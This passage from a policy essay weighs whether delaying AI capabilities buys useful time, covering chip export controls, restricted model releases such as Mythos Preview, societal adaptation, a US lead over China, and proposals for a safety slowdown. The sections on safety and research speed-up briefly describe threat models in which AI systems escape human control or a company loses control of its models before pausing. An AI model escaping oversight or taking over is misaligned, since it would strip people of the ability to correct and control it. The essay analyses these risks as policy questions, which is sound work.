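The chip controls have no comparable remedy, and American officials have not agreed on what the controls are for. In the same interview, Toner recalled that officials first stressed military uses and human rights abuses, which often need much smaller chips. They later stressed China's ability to build very advanced AI. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defined winning as selling more chips than China. A large sale of Nvidia chips to a Chinese company would be a success by his definition, but a failure if the aim is to limit China's ability to build very advanced AI. Without an agreed aim, nobody can tell when the controls have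 gained enough time.

Having paid staff greatly increased how much work got done. Mozilla's engineers fixed hundreds of flaws in a month while volunteer maintainers fell further behind. Anthropic offered far more in free use of its model than it donated to open-source security groups, which made it easier to find flaws than to get them fixed.

Money was not always enough. The American government could afford tests in February 2020 but did not have reliable ones. Hong Kong had plenty of vaccine but did not get two doses to most of its oldest residents before Omicron arrived. The share of people or systems that have received protection is a better measure of preparation than spending.

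Access to the thing being delayed matters much more for AI than it did for COVID-19. A closed border keeps out a virus but not information about it, so Australians could prepare for a disease that few of them had caught. An access restriction keeps a dangerous model away from attackers and from many people who need it for defence. Both groups lost access in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* takes the episode as a sign that AI is advancing far faster than the institutions that govern it.

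Some preparation does not require the newest model. Mozilla had used older public models to build its system for finding flaws before it received Mythos Preview. A hospital needs no AI model to separate its equipment from the internet or to practise working without computers.

### Plans for ending a control

Australia eventually tied its reopening to the share of adults with two vaccine doses. A target like this works better than a date when nobody knows how long preparation will take. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on the date it had set, but the model's safeguards were still weak. Anthropic announced no end for its restriction on Mythos Preview, so defenders couldn't tell how long they had. It released a model of the same class to the public nine weeks later.

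The ban on EUV machines has been in place since 2019 without an end date, and this may be sensible. It aims to keep China behind a moving frontier, so no single piece of work will make it unnecessary. Announcing an end date could weaken China's incentive to develop its own machines, but only if the Chinese government believed it, which is doubtful after so many changes to the chip rules. It would be more useful to review regularly whether the ban still keeps Chinese factories behind and whether Chinese substitutes have made it pointless.

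Australia and New Zealand came closest to meeting all six conditions, although they began without a known remedy or a plan for reopening. The release of Mythos Preview met most of the conditions for large software companies but few for volunteers and hospitals. GPT-2's staged release met several but achieved little because the model was not very dangerous, and even a well-designed delay is justified only if it postpones enough harm.

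### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

The value of preparation also depends on what the time is for, and supporters of some form of delay disagree about this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) aims to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states. It treats this as a lasting task, like restricting access to enriched uranium, and proposes three kinds of measures.

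One way to delay the spread of AI capabilities is to track every advanced AI chip. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report each resale or move. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down if someone took them to an unauthorized country. A second way is to guard model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing them. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think American companies can realistically keep weights from a rival superpower. Trying could take years and would drive away many of the Chinese researchers those companies rely on.

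The third is to make AI services harder to misuse, partly by checking who the customers are. A virologist could then get help that an anonymous user could not. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models with an expert virologist's skills, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

Toner replied that this approach would become less effective and more intrusive every year, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Toner extended the comparison with uranium by imagining a world in which a bomb needs less and less of it. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

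A rough calculation shows how quickly AI training could become hard to monitor. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, eight chips will be enough after about six and a half years; if it falls tenfold a year, after about three. A government can keep track of buildings with 10,000 chips, but it would need very intrusive surveillance to find every set of eight.

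Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train models and their performance on benchmarks. The correlation is a good reason to think that limiting compute limits what terrorists can do now. But it does not answer Toner's objection, because a given ability may not always need the same amount of compute.

Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer to make society more resilient. For cyberattacks, this could mean helping power and water companies improve their security and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines or drugs that work against many viruses. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these as illustrations.

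Toner and many advocates of nonproliferation both accept some delay, and disagree mainly about what to do afterward, when the capability has become cheap. Toner supports limited measures that postpone the spread of a dangerous capability, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for some months. Toner finds that many advocates, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two.

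Better forecasts can also lengthen the buffer. Companies already test how much their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. An early warning from these tests lets preparation start months sooner, with almost no ongoing burden, because nobody has to lose access to anything.

Toner acknowledges that resilience also has limits. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Several new threats could also arrive within a few years, faster than governments can respond. Toner does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

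Toner's position seems stronger for hacking than for biology. Programmers can fix software in weeks, and they can use the same models as attackers to find flaws. New vaccines and disease monitoring take much longer, and one successful attack could kill a great many people. Postponing open-weight models with expert virology skills is therefore easier to justify, even if the delay lasts only a few years. The delay would do the most good if governments spent those years on the measures Toner describes.

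### What adaptation involves

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe how AI leads to harm as a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Export controls and access restrictions act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the rest, in three ways:

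- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example through better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them.
- Defence keeps dangerous use from succeeding, for example by fixing flaws before attackers exploit them.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack has succeeded, for example with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

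Measures that limit the damage from an attack deserve more attention than they received during Project Glasswing, which concentrated on finding and fixing flaws. Backup power, for example, helps a hospital no matter which flaw an attacker used, and the hospital can install it without knowing anything about the latest AI model.

Bernardi and colleagues propose that societies repeatedly assess the risks of a new capability, find and compare possible responses, then put the best ones into practice and measure the results. They call a society resilient if it can do this well. Even after people widely understood the danger of smoking, it took decades to act on it. Organisations may not know about a threat, may lack the money or staff to respond, or may need other countries to act as well.

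For Mythos Preview, the first two steps took little time. Anthropic found the danger in its own tests, and the need to repair the software was clear. The third step, making and installing the repairs, took much longer. Anthropic published figures on patches but not on whether users had installed them. If a delay is too short for the slowest step, speeding up that step may help more than extending the delay. For example, more staff to check reports would have helped open-source projects more than another month with the model.

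Bernardi and colleagues warn that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. For example, removing virology knowledge from a model could hinder students and scientists who fight disease. The researchers recommend staged release, which gives society time to adapt, and funding for that adaptation.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on nonproliferation. They agree that slowing change can buy valuable time but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

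Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI transforms society. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes endanger lives. There are good reasons for such caution. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

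But slow adoption also hurts defence. A hospital has to test new security software before relying on it, while a criminal can try a new model the day it comes out. Organisations that change more slowly need more time to prepare, so a delay of a few weeks helps them less.

### Using the time to stay ahead

Some supporters of chip controls see the lead itself as the benefit. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies should aim to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. Anthropic expects AI by then to be powerful enough to automate repression and change the military balance. A large lead would give democracies time to strengthen their cyber defences and set international rules. Anthropic wants the government to secure this lead by stopping chip smuggling, closing off foreign data centres, tightening equipment controls and acting against distillation.

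Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, and its target is far beyond what the controls have achieved so far. It cites an estimate that stricter rules would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. In the simple compute model, a follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute trails by about 16 months if, each year, its compute doubles and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third. If the requirement instead falls to a tenth each year, the lag is about 10 months. Chinese developers have so far done better than this model predicts, partly through distillation. A lead of more than a year therefore seems possible, but only if the United States also limits distillation and efficiency improves fairly slowly.

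Much of that lead would not be due to the controls. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, limited capital also holds back Chinese developers. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The United States could also lose part of its advantage for reasons that chip controls can't address. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports a Stanford study's finding that the flow of technology experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle.

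In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes Anthropic's sense of urgency. Anthropic thinks a military could put a new AI capability to use within weeks. Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that their main effects take decades. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also argues that China is slower than the United States at spreading new technology through its economy. Its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

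If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, a lead of a few months in 2026 is worth little. The controls' lasting drawbacks then matter more, because China has time to build its own chip industry and become less vulnerable to future controls. If AI transforms military power within two or three years, most of those drawbacks come too late to matter. A control that is worthwhile on Anthropic's timeline can therefore be a mistake on Ding's. Cyber operations are the strongest case for Anthropic's view, since Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws without any change to an army's equipment or organisation.

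### Using the time for safety

Others want time to make the most advanced AI safe. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries would develop more capable systems over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

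Daniel Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that racing could lead to mass unemployment, a world war or AI systems that nobody can control. He expects even the slowdown to transform the world, with economic output potentially doubling every year. If so, people would lose much less from delay than it seems, because they would still get large benefits from AI while they waited.

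The scenario also comes with a rough draft of a plan for a company that has to act without such an agreement, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. The plan assumes that a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors. The company keeps improving its models until they can automate AI research and safety work. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to work on safety with the models' help. It saves the rest because the AI systems that later take over the work will need time to proceed carefully.

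Pausing late allows more safety research per month because the models are more capable, but the company may lose control of them before it pauses. The draft accepts this risk to have more time at the most productive stage. It still calls a takeover by AI systems with harmful goals arguably the most likely outcome, because a lead of this length is too short to make them safe. It also expects companies to behave less responsibly in practice.

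A lead only helps with safety if the leader is willing to give it up. A company that is four months ahead and pauses for three has only one month left, and its investors and government may object long before then. The draft notes that a leader loses much less of its lead by slowing down if its competitors depend heavily on models and methods that leak from it, because they then slow down too. The same would be true of Chinese developers to the extent that they rely on distilling American models.

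### If AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could matter more if AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. If research runs three times as fast and a follower stays six months behind, the leader's advantage equals 18 months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic expects a lead in compute to grow in this way, because a company with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and build AI systems that are better at research.

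The lag might also shrink. If the follower's research speeds up just as much, it could close in two months a gap that used to take six. Anthropic says Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their research. The lead would grow fastest if the leader kept its best AI systems for research to itself, but then defenders elsewhere could not use them either.

Faster research makes preparation harder in both cases. Hospitals still need months to replace equipment, and a vaccine trial still has to wait to see who falls ill. If three times as many dangerous capabilities appear each year, defenders have a third as long to deal with each one before the next. AI can help them write patches and design vaccines, but slow steps involving people and physical equipment will take up more of the remaining time. Each month of delay would then be more valuable, but a control that gains only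 a month or two would be less likely to give defenders enough time.

How much AI will speed up AI research is uncertain. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research but find its effect on the pace of AI development less clear. Kapoor and colleagues think AI has improved much more on tasks whose answers a computer can check than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models.

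### Whether a lead calms or intensifies a race

Anthropic argues that close competition makes AI less safe. Companies that fear being overtaken release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A longer lead would relieve this pressure.

Controls that gain only a few months may intensify the race. The follower sees that its rival wants to keep it behind, but it is still close enough to hope to catch up. The leader knows that one mistake could lose it the lead, so it has little reason to slow down. Events in 2026 partly fit this worry. Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier, and the leading American companies kept releasing new models rapidly. But those companies also compete with each other, and would probably have hurried even without Chinese rivals.

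Ding also doubts that a large lead would be safer. ChinAI cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams to a race makes it more dangerous when capability is low but can make it safer when capability is high. This is limited support for Ding's position, because the result concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of the lead.

Hendrycks and colleagues raise a more direct objection. They expect a country that sees its rival approaching a decisive advantage in AI to sabotage the rival's project, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. A two-year lead might therefore relieve pressure on companies but alarm rival governments. The danger of sabotage would depend on what the trailing country thought the leader meant to do with the time.

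A verified agreement could make a slowdown safer for both sides, because neither would have to trust the other's promises. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress recommends using the government's talks with China to prepare guidelines and verification methods. Some of those methods could rely on AI chips, which Toner considers promising, though the approach needs much more technical work.

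Chip controls could help or hinder such an agreement. They give the United States something to offer in return for Chinese restraint, and they keep the number of very large computing clusters small enough to inspect. But Ding warns that tighter controls make China less willing to cooperate on safety, especially if verification depends on devices inside American chips. That kind of verification would also require China to keep using American chips, which the controls give it a reason to replace.
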